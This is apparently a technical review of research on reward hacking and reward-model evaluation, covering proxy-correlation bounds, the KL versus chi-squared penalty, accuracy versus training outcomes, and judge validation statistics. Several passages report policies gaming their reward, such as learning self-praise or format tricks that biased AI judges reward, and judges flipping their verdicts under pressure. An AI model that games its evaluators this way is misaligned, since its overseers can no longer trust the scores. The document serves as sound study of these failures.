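A correlation can guarantee an improvement if the new policy stays close enough to the reference policy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as *r-correlated* if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward on the reference policy's behavior. It defines *reward hacking* as what occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy did.

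The first definition excludes a score that was never related to what people wanted. The second gives a clear threshold. Best-of-100 with the flawed scorer still beats a random output, so it is not yet reward hacking, but best-of-1,000 is. An earlier definition of an "unhackable" proxy allowed only proxies equivalent to the true reward, which is too strict to be useful.

Let G_true and G_proxy be the rises in average true reward and average proxy score over the reference policy, each in standard deviations under that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

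G_true ≥ (1/r) · [G_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², is the average of π/π_ref − 1 over the new policy's outputs. It is 0 when the two policies are the same and large when the new policy often produces outputs that the old one rarely produced.

The bound comes from writing the proxy score as r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error uncorrelated with the true reward. Moving to the new policy can change the average of any quantity with a standard deviation of 1 by at most √χ², so the error can contribute at most √(1 − r²) · √χ² to the rise in score. Subtracting that from the rise in score leaves r times the smallest possible rise in true reward, and dividing by r gives the bound.

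A developer can therefore maximize a quantity based on the right-hand side:

average proxy score − λ√χ², where λ = σ_proxy · √(1 − r²)

The penalty λ grows as the correlation falls. Measured in standard deviations of the proxy score, it is 0.20 at a correlation of 0.98, 0.60 at 0.8 and 0.95 at 0.3. The policy must therefore stay closer to its starting point when the scorer agrees less with people.

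RLHF normally penalizes the KL divergence instead of the chi-squared divergence, and the KL divergence grows much more slowly as the policy changes. A policy that always produced the output the flawed scorer rates highest would make that output 1,000 times as common as before. The KL divergence would be only 6.9, because it averages the logarithm of that ratio, while the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1, would be 999.

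Laidlaw and colleagues tested the KL and chi-squared penalties on four simulated tasks and on RLHF, where a large reward model supplied the true reward. In the RLHF task, the true reward was 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 after optimization without a penalty. It was 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best chi-squared penalty. Both penalties prevented hacking, and the difference between them was smaller than the variation between training runs with the KL penalty.

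In the simulations, it mattered more whether the penalty covered the situations a policy ended up in or only its choice of action. In the glucose task, giving slightly less insulin at each step changes each action only a little but eventually takes the patient far outside the healthy range. There is no such distinction for a chatbot that gives a single answer.

The method has two practical weaknesses. The researchers used the true reward to pick the penalty's strength, which a developer couldn't do. The formula for λ avoids this but needs the correct correlation, including the effect of very rare outputs. If a validation set contained none of the flawed scorer's bad outputs, the measured correlation would be 1 and the formula would set the penalty to 0.

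Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst case directly. They assume that the true reward could be any function with a correlation of r with the proxy, work out which one would be worst for the current policy, and improve the policy against that. The resulting bound is

G_true ≥ r · G_proxy − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G_proxy²)

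The next table applies both bounds to best-of-16 with normal scores, for which χ² is (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), or about 7.3.

| Correlation r | Actual gain in quality | Minimum from Laidlaw and colleagues | Minimum from Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.53 | −2.68 | −1.41 |
| 0.8 | 1.41 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.98 | 1.73 | 1.25 | 1.33 |

The newer bound is always at least as high as the older one, but both are positive exactly when G_proxy exceeds √(1 − r²) · √χ². For best-of-N with normal scores, this requires N to be at most 21 at a correlation of 0.8 and at most 2 at 0.3.

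Both bounds are far below the actual gains at low correlations because they must also hold for non-normal scorers, including the flawed one. If a policy always produces the output that the flawed scorer rates highest, the newer bound allows a loss of 2.99 standard deviations, which is exactly the loss that occurs. The example is therefore the worst case that its correlation permits.

In the experiments, Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case rewards than the earlier method's, as expected, since they were trained for that. More usefully, they remained competitive on the true reward. The researchers say there is still no principled way to choose r. They tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose, and was 0.4 for RLHF.

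### Weak agreement and exploitability are separate faults

A scorer is exploitable if the optimizer can reach outputs that combine high scores with low quality. The scorer with a correlation of 0.3 and normal errors is inefficient but not exploitable, because its choices keep improving as N grows. The flawed scorer is exploitable even though it agrees with people almost perfectly. This is one reason a more accurate reward model may not train a better policy.

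The two faults also need different repairs. Changing the flawed output's score from 2 to −1 removes the danger but raises the correlation only from 0.98 to 1. The weak scorer has no single output to fix, so improving it means reducing its errors across all outputs, for example with better labels or by averaging several scorers whose errors differ.

Targeted repairs to a proxy reward can work in practice. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a policy on a hand-written proxy and collect preferences between its behavior and a reference policy's. They learn a correction that mainly lowers the proxy's score for the rejected behavior, then repeat the process. On standard reward-hacking tasks, this took substantially fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. The preferences were simulated and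 the tasks didn't involve language, so the result might be less clear with human labels for chatbots.

Whether an error does harm also depends on the optimizer. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyzes policy gradient methods, which RLHF normally uses. Errors on outputs that the initial policy almost never produces have a negligible effect on these methods. Some errors even help, because training can stall on mediocre outputs, and scoring those too low steers the policy away from them. But an output that the policy produces once in 1,000 episodes is not rare enough to be safe, because it would appear about 1,000 times in a run of a million episodes, like the one in the summarization study.

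A stronger optimizer can find rarer flaws in a scorer. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note that most known examples of reward hacking are benign. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed, flawed objective produces a catastrophe, while limiting its capabilities to the right degree produces valuable outcomes. A scorer that was safe to optimize with one policy may therefore be unsafe with a more capable one, even if its correlation with human labels on the reference policy's outputs hasn't changed. Pan and colleagues saw a small version of this in the traffic task, where only the larger policies learned to stop the car, though the proxy was the same for all of them.

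## Whether better agreement produces better trained models

Reward models that agree better with labels usually pick better answers in best-of-N sampling. Agreement is a weaker predictor of how well a reward model will train a policy, and in some experiments the more accurate reward model produced the worse policy.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured both links in one experiment. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data after flipping a different share of the labels for each. Every reward model then took a turn as the true reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each one they compared the proxy's pairwise accuracy on RewardBench with this ratio:

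(rise in true reward from optimizing the proxy) / (rise in true reward from optimizing the true reward itself)

A ratio of 1 means the proxy's errors did not make the resulting policy any worse, and a negative ratio means reward hacking. The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Wen and colleagues call the link weak, which seems to understate a correlation of 0.75, but proxies with similar accuracy did produce policies of quite different quality. The proxies differed mainly in how much random noise their labels contained. Reward models from different developers also differ in their biases, so accuracy may be a worse predictor of policy quality for them.

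Accuracy predicted PPO results best when the test paired a top answer with a middling one, and best-of-N results best when it paired a middling answer with a poor one. PPO moves the policy further than best-of-N does, so the scorer has to correctly judge answers better than those the policy wrote at the start. Drawing the test answers from the policy made less difference. The correlation between accuracy and results rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, and fell for best-of-N, from 0.75 to 0.64.

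*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gap between the two uses. In most of the benchmark, a reward model must find the one right answer among four. The researchers also had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks, and the results had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' RewardBench 2 scores. Most of those questions were about mathematics, code, facts or precise instructions, so the correlation shows that accurate reward models find correct answers but is weaker evidence about matching people's tastes.

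The team then used each of 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. A comparable model trained on the same preferences without a reward model scored 60.3. Reward models with very low RewardBench 2 scores trained worse policies, but those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy close to 60.3.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than that. Their developers had started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy was Tulu 3, a different model built on the same Llama base. Performance also dropped when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading that reward model.

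### Which kind of agreement predicts the result

Experiments like these rarely ask people to judge the trained models, because that is expensive. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did so in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, which tested nine popular reward models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them all. The team used each reward model's scores to train a separate version of Llama with DPO, a direct alignment method. They then put the nine versions on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 blind votes.

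The best version scored 1216 on Arena's scale, the worst 1172, and the untrained model 1178. The 44-point gap means people would prefer the best version to the worst about 56% of the time. Only four of the nine reward models produced a clear improvement, and four produced versions that scored slightly below the untrained model.

Among these nine reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse models after training. All nine did well on that benchmark, so their scores differed little, and some developers may have tuned their reward models to it. Malik and colleagues later saw signs of such tuning.

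The best predictor of the trained models' quality was pairwise accuracy on 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, with a correlation of 0.77. With only nine models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. The true correlation is probably lower than 0.77 because Frick and colleagues picked this statistic as the best of many.

System-level agreement, meaning how well a reward model's ranking of 20 chatbots matched the human ranking, had almost no correlation with the quality of the model trained with it. A judge whose errors average out may be good enough for a leaderboard, but training uses its judgments of individual answers, all from one model. A reward model's score in its weakest categories predicted the trained model's quality slightly better than its average score did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any subject that the reward model judges badly.

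Newer benchmarks are designed to be more closely linked to training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on individual users' preferences and reports that its scores correlate more strongly with both best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) recommends using the degree of over-optimization to help design benchmarks, but not as the end goal.

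### Why an accurate scorer can teach slowly

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best of the sampled answers. Reinforcement learning also uses how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model makes this training slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to write.

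The argument is easiest to follow for a simplified policy that stores one adjustable number for each possible answer and turns these numbers into probabilities. Policy gradient training changes the number for answer y at the rate

π(y) · [r(y) − r̄]

where π(y) is the probability of the answer, r(y) its score and r̄ the average score of the policy's answers. Answers that score above average become more likely. If all the likely answers have nearly the same score, the bracket is close to zero for each of them. For the unlikely answers, π(y) is close to zero. Nothing changes much either way. In fact, the length of the gradient, which combines all these rates, can't exceed the standard deviation of the scores across the policy's own answers.

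A small gradient could still grow quickly once training starts. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that when the variance of the scores is low, the gradient also changes slowly. For real language models as well as the simplified one, the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(variance of the scores)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy score, because a policy that hardly changes can't improve on any measure. The bound doesn't include accuracy, since squeezing scores together lowers their variance without changing their order.

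Suppose a policy writes answers A, B and C equally often and almost never writes D, which is gibberish. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, so the policy's average is 0.6. Three scorers all use a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Squeezed scorer | Scorer that swaps B and C | Scorer that swaps A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for A, B, C, D | 1.00, 0.99, 0.98, 0 | 1.0, 0.4, 0.7, 0 | 0.7, 1.0, 0.4, 0 |
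| Pairs in the right order | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Variance on the policy's answers | 0.00007 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Initial speed of true improvement | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| True value after unlimited training | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The squeezed scorer makes no mistakes, but it uses nearly its whole scale to separate gibberish from everything else. The scorer that swaps B and C improves the policy 15 times as fast at first, and both end with a policy that always writes A. The scorer that swaps A and B has the same accuracy and variance as the one that swaps B and C, and it improves the policy just as fast at first. But it ends with a policy that always writes B, so the true value rises and then falls back to where it started.

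Stretching the squeezed scores would fix the problem in this example. GRPO, a popular training algorithm, does something similar by dividing each prompt's scores by their spread. Razin and colleagues say the implications of their theory also hold for GRPO, but this rescaling would remove most of the difference here.

In their main experiment, a large reward model supplied the true reward. The team trained five smaller reward models on different mixtures of data and made a sixth by squeezing the true reward's scores closer together. They then used each of the six to train the same 2.8-billion-parameter policy.

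| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training pairs from the policy | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Half from the policy | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| None from the policy | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Across all six reward models, the rise in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. For the first couple of passes, some of the flawed reward models trained the policy faster than the true reward did.

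Those negative correlations are due in large part to the artificial sixth model. Variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rank the five ordinary reward models in the same order, so the experiment can't show which of the two made a reward model better for training. It does show that accuracy on other models' answers, which most benchmarks measure, can be misleading. Of the five, the reward model trained on none of the policy's answers had the highest accuracy on other models' answers and the lowest variance.

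Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With a flawed reward model, the true reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. The advantage of high variance is therefore greatest in short runs, which are common.

The variance also depends on the policy, because a reward model may separate one policy's answers well and another's hardly at all. When Razin and colleagues paired four public reward models with several policies, the best reward model differed from policy to policy. This may be one reason Malik and colleagues saw worse results with reward models built on a different model from the policy. High variance alone was not enough, though. Training with the highest-variance reward model raised that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise to match.

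### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Generative reward models output reasons for their verdicts, so researchers can check whether those reasons make sense. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such judges with almost the same accuracy. HelpSteer3 is another set of human preferences, and PPE is the set of votes that Frick's team collected.

| Benchmark | Accuracy: RRM-32B | Accuracy: Qwen3-14B | Right verdicts with unsound reasons: RRM-32B | Right verdicts with unsound reasons: Qwen3-14B |
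|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

A judge might prefer an answer for an unsound reason, such as its bullet points, when the answer is actually better because it comforts someone whose presentation went badly. A policy trained on such verdicts can learn to add bullet points. When Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B each served as the judge for training the same policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B, the policy kept improving on benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding and general chat, but with RRM-32B its performance collapsed.

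Lai and colleagues then compared seven judges. Label accuracy correlated with the trained policy's average benchmark score at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the preference set. The share of verdicts that were right for sound reasons correlated with that score at 0.92 to 0.96.

One judge, RRM-32B, causes most of that contrast. Without it, the published scores give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for accuracy with sound reasons. Accuracy was thus a fair guide to the other six judges, but it did not predict that training with RRM-32B would ruin the policy.

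Rewarding a judge for sound reasons as well as correct verdicts also produced a better trained model. When a 14-billion-parameter judge was rewarded only for correct verdicts, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts that had unsound reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. The policy trained with this judge averaged 59.4 on the benchmarks, compared with 61.7 for the policy trained with a judge that had to get both the verdict and the reasons right.

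Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons from the human labels and, for HelpSteer3, from reviewers' comments. In the benchmark tests, it also assessed whether each judge's reasons matched the reference reasons. A judge's reasons may therefore count as sound partly because they resemble Gemini's, and some of the gain may come from training a small judge to reason like a stronger one.

### Corrupted labels that accuracy barely registers

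People may not notice when someone replaces their preference with its opposite. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online annotators to choose the better of two AI answers for 20 prompts each. After four of the choices, the next page showed the answer the person had rejected, labeled as their selection, and asked them to explain why it was better. Annotators failed to object in 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

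One person had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to Venus, the morning star. After the answers were swapped, the person praised the other one, which calls Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate. In other cases the explanation fitted the original choice, as if the person half remembered it. About 40% of the annotators showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine described them in a questionnaire afterwards but hadn't objected to any.

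The 91% result suggests that many preferences between chatbot answers are weakly held, as do the inconsistent ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues found. Wu's annotators agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. But the 91% is not an error rate for human labels, because an ordinary labeling system records the first click and doesn't swap anything, and the annotators in that experiment could no longer see the two answers side by side.

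AI judges had a different weakness, in that a follow-up message could make them abandon their original choice. Wu falsely told 15 judges that they had chosen the other answer, without pressuring them to agree. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Several relied on rereading their own explanation to reject the false claim. When the first reply contained only a verdict, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When Wu correctly stated the judge's choice but urged it to reconsider, the median judge changed its choice 91% of the time.

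Wu then tested how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate by flipping between 10% and 50% of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of 160,800 pairs. Wu measured the reward signal by the average margin, which is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The margin halved at 16% wrong labels for DeBERTa, which has 86 million parameters, and at 33% for Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion.

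Pairwise accuracy barely reflected the damage. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered it by 0.9 percentage points, too little for most developers to notice. With 30% flipped, DeBERTa's accuracy was still above 61%, and it fell to 50%, the level of random guessing, only when half the labels were wrong.

The Bradley-Terry model explains much of this. Suppose 95% of people prefer answer A to answer B, which is a margin of 2.9. If 16.3% of the labels are then flipped at random, the share for A falls to 0.95 × 0.837 + 0.05 × 0.163 = 80%, and the margin halves to 1.4. A still ranks above B, so accuracy is the same.

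A smaller margin also does little harm by itself. Halving every score doesn't change which responses best-of-N picks, and in reinforcement learning it has the same effect as doubling the KL penalty, which a developer can undo. Changes in how the reward model ranks responses do more harm, and these also occurred. The model reversed its preference on 11% of the test pairs when 10% of the labels were flipped, and on 20% when 30% were flipped. Some of these reversals were probably on close pairs where either order is defensible.

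Which labels are wrong matters as much as how many are wrong. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the signal almost disappeared, and DeBERTa reversed its preference on 40% of test pairs. Flipping the 30% with the largest margins reversed its preference on only 23%. People are least sure about close pairs, so real mistakes are probably concentrated there. But Wu flipped the label on every close pair, whereas an unsure annotator would label about half of them correctly, so the test exaggerates the harm from real mistakes.

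Wu also used the corrupted reward models to choose the best of 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and measured the quality of the chosen answers with the uncorrupted model. The gain from choosing shrank as corruption increased, reaching zero at 50%. The highest score from every reward model still rose with the number of answers, but adding answers can never lower the highest score, even if the scores are random. A rising proxy score is therefore not evidence that best-of-N is working.

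### Errors on images that a scorer has selected

A judge can also distort the comparison between training methods. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared two ways to get more correct images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The first generated 16 images per prompt and had a vision-language model choose the best one. The second generated a single image from a version of the model trained by reinforcement learning on the GenEval detector's verdicts. People and two automated judges then decided whether the images for 398 prompts matched their prompts.

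| Judged by | Best-of-16 correct | Reinforcement learning correct | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 |
| Detector judge | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 |
| Vision-language judge | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 |

Reinforcement learning was ahead by 5.5 points in the human count (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 10.3) and by 6.5 points in a second check on new images. The detector judge's scores showed nearly twice the gap that people saw in the first check, and the vision-language judge's scores showed no gap. Only the vision-language judge's difference from the human result remains statistically significant after a correction for the study's many tests.

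On the 79 prompts that asked for objects in a particular position, such as one to the left of another, people judged reinforcement learning to be 37 points ahead of best-of-16. On the other 319 prompts, the two methods did about equally well.

The judges' errors fell unevenly on the two methods:

| Share of images the judge passed | Best-of-16 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Detector judge, correct images | 79% | 90% |
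| Detector judge, wrong images | 14% | 9% |
| Vision-language judge, correct images | 95% | 95% |
| Vision-language judge, wrong images | 35% | 19% |

The earlier correction for judge error assumed that a judge makes mistakes at the same rate on every system, but that assumption fails here for both judges. The detector judge works much like the reward that trained the model, and it marks that model's correct images as correct more often. The vision-language judge works much like the model that chose the best-of-16 images, and it misses many of the same mistakes.

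If the model that selects images and the model that judges them share a rare mistake, selection can make that mistake common. Suppose that for a hard prompt, 2% of images are correct, 4% are wrong in a way that vision-language models overlook, and 94% are plainly wrong. A vision-language judge would then accept 4 of every 98 randomly chosen wrong images, or about 4%. If a similar model picks the best of 16 images, there is a 63% chance that at least one is either correct or wrong in the way these models overlook, and two-thirds of the images in those two groups are wrong. The chosen image is therefore correct 21% of the time, wrong but convincing 42% of the time, and plainly wrong 37% of the time. The judge now accepts 42 of every 79 wrong images, or 53%, and the measured success rate is 63% when the true rate is 21%.

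If the judge's mistakes were independent of the picker's, its error rate on wrong images would have stayed at 4%. A judge validated on random images can therefore fail on selected ones. Reinforcement learning also selects, because it makes high-scoring outputs more common. Bhatnagar recommends using a judge of a different kind from both the reward and the picker, or checking the selected images by hand.

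In the same study, one scorer gave better results when used for training than when used to pick images. On the 258 prompts about objects the GenEval detector can recognize, using its score to choose among 16 images gave a correct image 43% of the time, compared with 46% for the vision-language picker. Training on the detector's score raised its figure to 55%. An image counted as correct only if both automated judges passed it, so the detector judge's tendency to favor the trained model may exaggerate the difference.

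### A bias that training discovers

A bias can spread through a policy's outputs even if it affects almost none of them at the start. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in an AI judge that scored answers against a rubric. The judge's ordinary score served as the clean reward. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained on that score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever its answer contained a certain feature: a specific word, a specific format, a blessing, or praise for the answer itself.

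The team tested each bias on general instructions and on health questions. In six of the eight runs, the proxy score kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. The policy never learned to use blessings in the instruction task or the special format in the health task, perhaps because it so rarely produced them.

Hacking began as early as step 68, for blessings in health answers, and as late as step 478, for self-praise in the instruction task. It generally began sooner when, early in training, the feature appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones, because the policy then picked up the feature while learning the task. Self-praise appeared more often in bad answers, so the policy took longer to learn that it increased the reward.

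An agreement test before training could easily have missed these biases, just as it could miss the rare bad output of the flawed scorer with a correlation of 0.98. If only 1 answer in 100 contains self-praise, the biased judge looks almost as accurate as an unbiased one until the policy learns to include self-praise in most answers.

The damage showed on separate benchmarks for the same tasks:

| Reward used in training | Instruction following | Health |
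|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean score | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for a specific word | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

On both tasks, the policy that learned self-praise ended up worse than before training. The health policy that learned to use a specific word still improved on the starting model, but by less than half as much as the policy trained on the clean score. The clean score also comes from an AI judge, so the experiment shows only the effect of the planted bias, not of any bias the judge already had.

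An AI judge might not have caught the problem afterwards either. On Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers, the instruction-following policy that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5, while the policy trained on the clean score got 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the habits the first policy had learned also earned it higher scores from the benchmark's judge.

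## How agreement should be measured and reported

If a study sets an agreement threshold for its judge in advance but doesn't name the statistic, the result is still open to interpretation. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) used AI judges to check whether disaster reports covered 15 kinds of information, such as casualties and funding. It planned to accept a judge whose agreement with a person reached 0.7 on 100 hand-scored items, but it didn't say which agreement statistic it would use.

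| Judge | Items with a verdict | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 90 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

All four judges pass on raw agreement, but only Gemini passes on kappa. Two pass on weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when a judge says "partly covered" and the person says "covered". Raw agreement was an especially easy test here because one of the three possible verdicts made up 72 of the 100 human labels, so a program that always gave that verdict would also have passed.

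Kumar reports both raw agreement and kappa and explains the ambiguity, but other problems remain. With 100 items, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's kappa runs from about 0.67 to 0.92, so even its pass is uncertain. Luna's kappa was 0.76 on reports by professionals and 0.47 on reports by AI models. Kumar was also the only annotator, so there is no measure of agreement between humans to compare these figures with.

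A fixed threshold would be a poor standard even if the statistic were named, because a score of 0.7 may be easy to reach on one task and impossible on another. Researchers have proposed several alternatives, some of which compare the judge with individual people, while others correct for the judge's errors.

### Testing whether a judge can replace an annotator

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether a judge matches a group of annotators at least as well as one of its own members does. The test has five steps:

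1. At least three people and the judge label the same 50 to 100 items.
2. The researcher sets one person aside and calculates, for each item, how well that person's label matches the labels of the others. The researcher then does the same for the judge's label.
3. The researcher finds the share of items on which the judge matches the others at least as well as the person does, and the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the judge does. Ties count toward both shares.
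4. A t-test checks whether the judge's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The allowance accounts for a judge costing less than a person. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.

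This choice can decide the result. Suppose each of three annotators matches the others better than the judge does on 20% of items, the judge does better on 10%, and they tie on the rest. The judge's share is then 80% and the person's is 90%. The judge passes with an allowance of 0.2 and 150 items, but with an allowance of 0.1 it would almost never pass, however many items people labeled. The test is therefore most lenient toward judges that replace experts, which makes sense if the main concern is cost, but less sense if a developer hired experts because mistakes would be serious.

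On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of six models from 2024 passed the test as a judge. The exception was MT-Bench, which had an average of only two annotators per item, so setting one aside usually left a single label to match. Results also differed within datasets. For photographs of skin lesions, the judges passed the test on questions about color but struggled with questions about shape.

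The test requires the same people to label every item, which rules out most crowdsourced data. *AltRA-Test*, by the same three researchers and others, removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the judge's label, and checks how much Krippendorff's alpha falls, repeating this many times with resampled items. By default, the judge may increase disagreement, measured as 1 − alpha, by at most 10%. For example, if the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, alpha must stay above 0.56 when the judge's labels are included.

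In simulations with known correct answers and 200 items, the newer test passed 98% of the judges that were more accurate than the simulated people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it passed 88% of the more accurate judges. On real data, judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairs. That number rose to 95 when a judge could pass with any of up to five prompting methods, though extra attempts give more chances to pass by luck.

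Calderon and colleagues recommend the newer test only where the alpha among human annotators is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs fall below that, including one of image pairs at 0.12 and one of videos at 0.04. The test therefore often can't give a meaningful result for preference labels, the kind used to train most reward models. Both tests also depend on which annotators are chosen. A judge can pass because the annotators were careless, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to publish the human agreement and describe who the annotators were.

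### Letting raters accept more than one label

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a good judge can look bad when people must choose one label but think two are reasonable. It proposes asking people to mark every label they consider reasonable.

Suppose people must say whether each of two comments is toxic:

| | Comment A | Comment B |
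|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" is reasonable | 52% | 40% |
| Both labels are reasonable | 0% | 60% |
| Only "not toxic" is reasonable | 48% | 0% |
| Choose "toxic" when they must pick one | 52% | 52% |

For Comment B, the table assumes that one in five of the people who accept both labels picks "toxic". People's forced choices then split the same way on both comments. A judge that calls both comments toxic disagrees with 48% of people's choices on each, even though nobody thinks "toxic" is wrong for Comment B.

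Guerdan and colleagues write the observed choices for an item as

O = F · E · θ

where θ is the share of people who would accept each set of labels after careful thought, E describes their careless mistakes, and F describes how they pick one label from a set. People and judges may have different habits for picking. If people give doubtful comments the benefit of the doubt and the judge doesn't, a low agreement score partly measures that difference in habit.

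In one study, five commercial models rated the toxicity of comments. The judge that ranked best under the usual validation method performed 34% worse than the judge selected after allowing for multiple acceptable labels.

For yes/no questions, the remedy can be as simple as adding a "maybe" option and telling people to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. But existing datasets contain only forced choices, so a developer has to collect new labels or make assumptions about F. The developer must also decide how many people have to accept "toxic" before a comment counts as toxic. Guerdan and colleagues call this a policy decision, and developers can't derive it from an agreement statistic.

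### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

If people have checked enough of a judge's verdicts, a developer can estimate the true pass rate from the one the judge reports. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

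Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. Suppose sensitivity is 0.9, specificity is 0.7, and the judge has scored 1,000 answers from each of two systems. Suppose also that people have labeled 100 good and 100 bad answers to measure the judge's error rates.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 70% | 60% |
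| Corrected pass rate | 67% | 50% |
| 95% confidence interval | about 57–76% | about 40–60% |

The correction moves B's score by 10 points and A's by only 3. This judge overstates every true pass rate below 75% and understates every rate above it. If it had passed 30% of a system's answers, the corrected rate would be zero, because the judge would pass 30% even if every answer were bad.

The confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in the error rates as well as in the observed rate. With n judged answers, m₁ labeled good answers and m₀ labeled bad ones, the variance of the corrected rate θ is approximately

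[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where p is the observed rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. Judging more answers shrinks only the first term. An interval based on that term alone, without the correction, would put System A at 70% plus or minus 3 points, which suggests far more precision than the data support.

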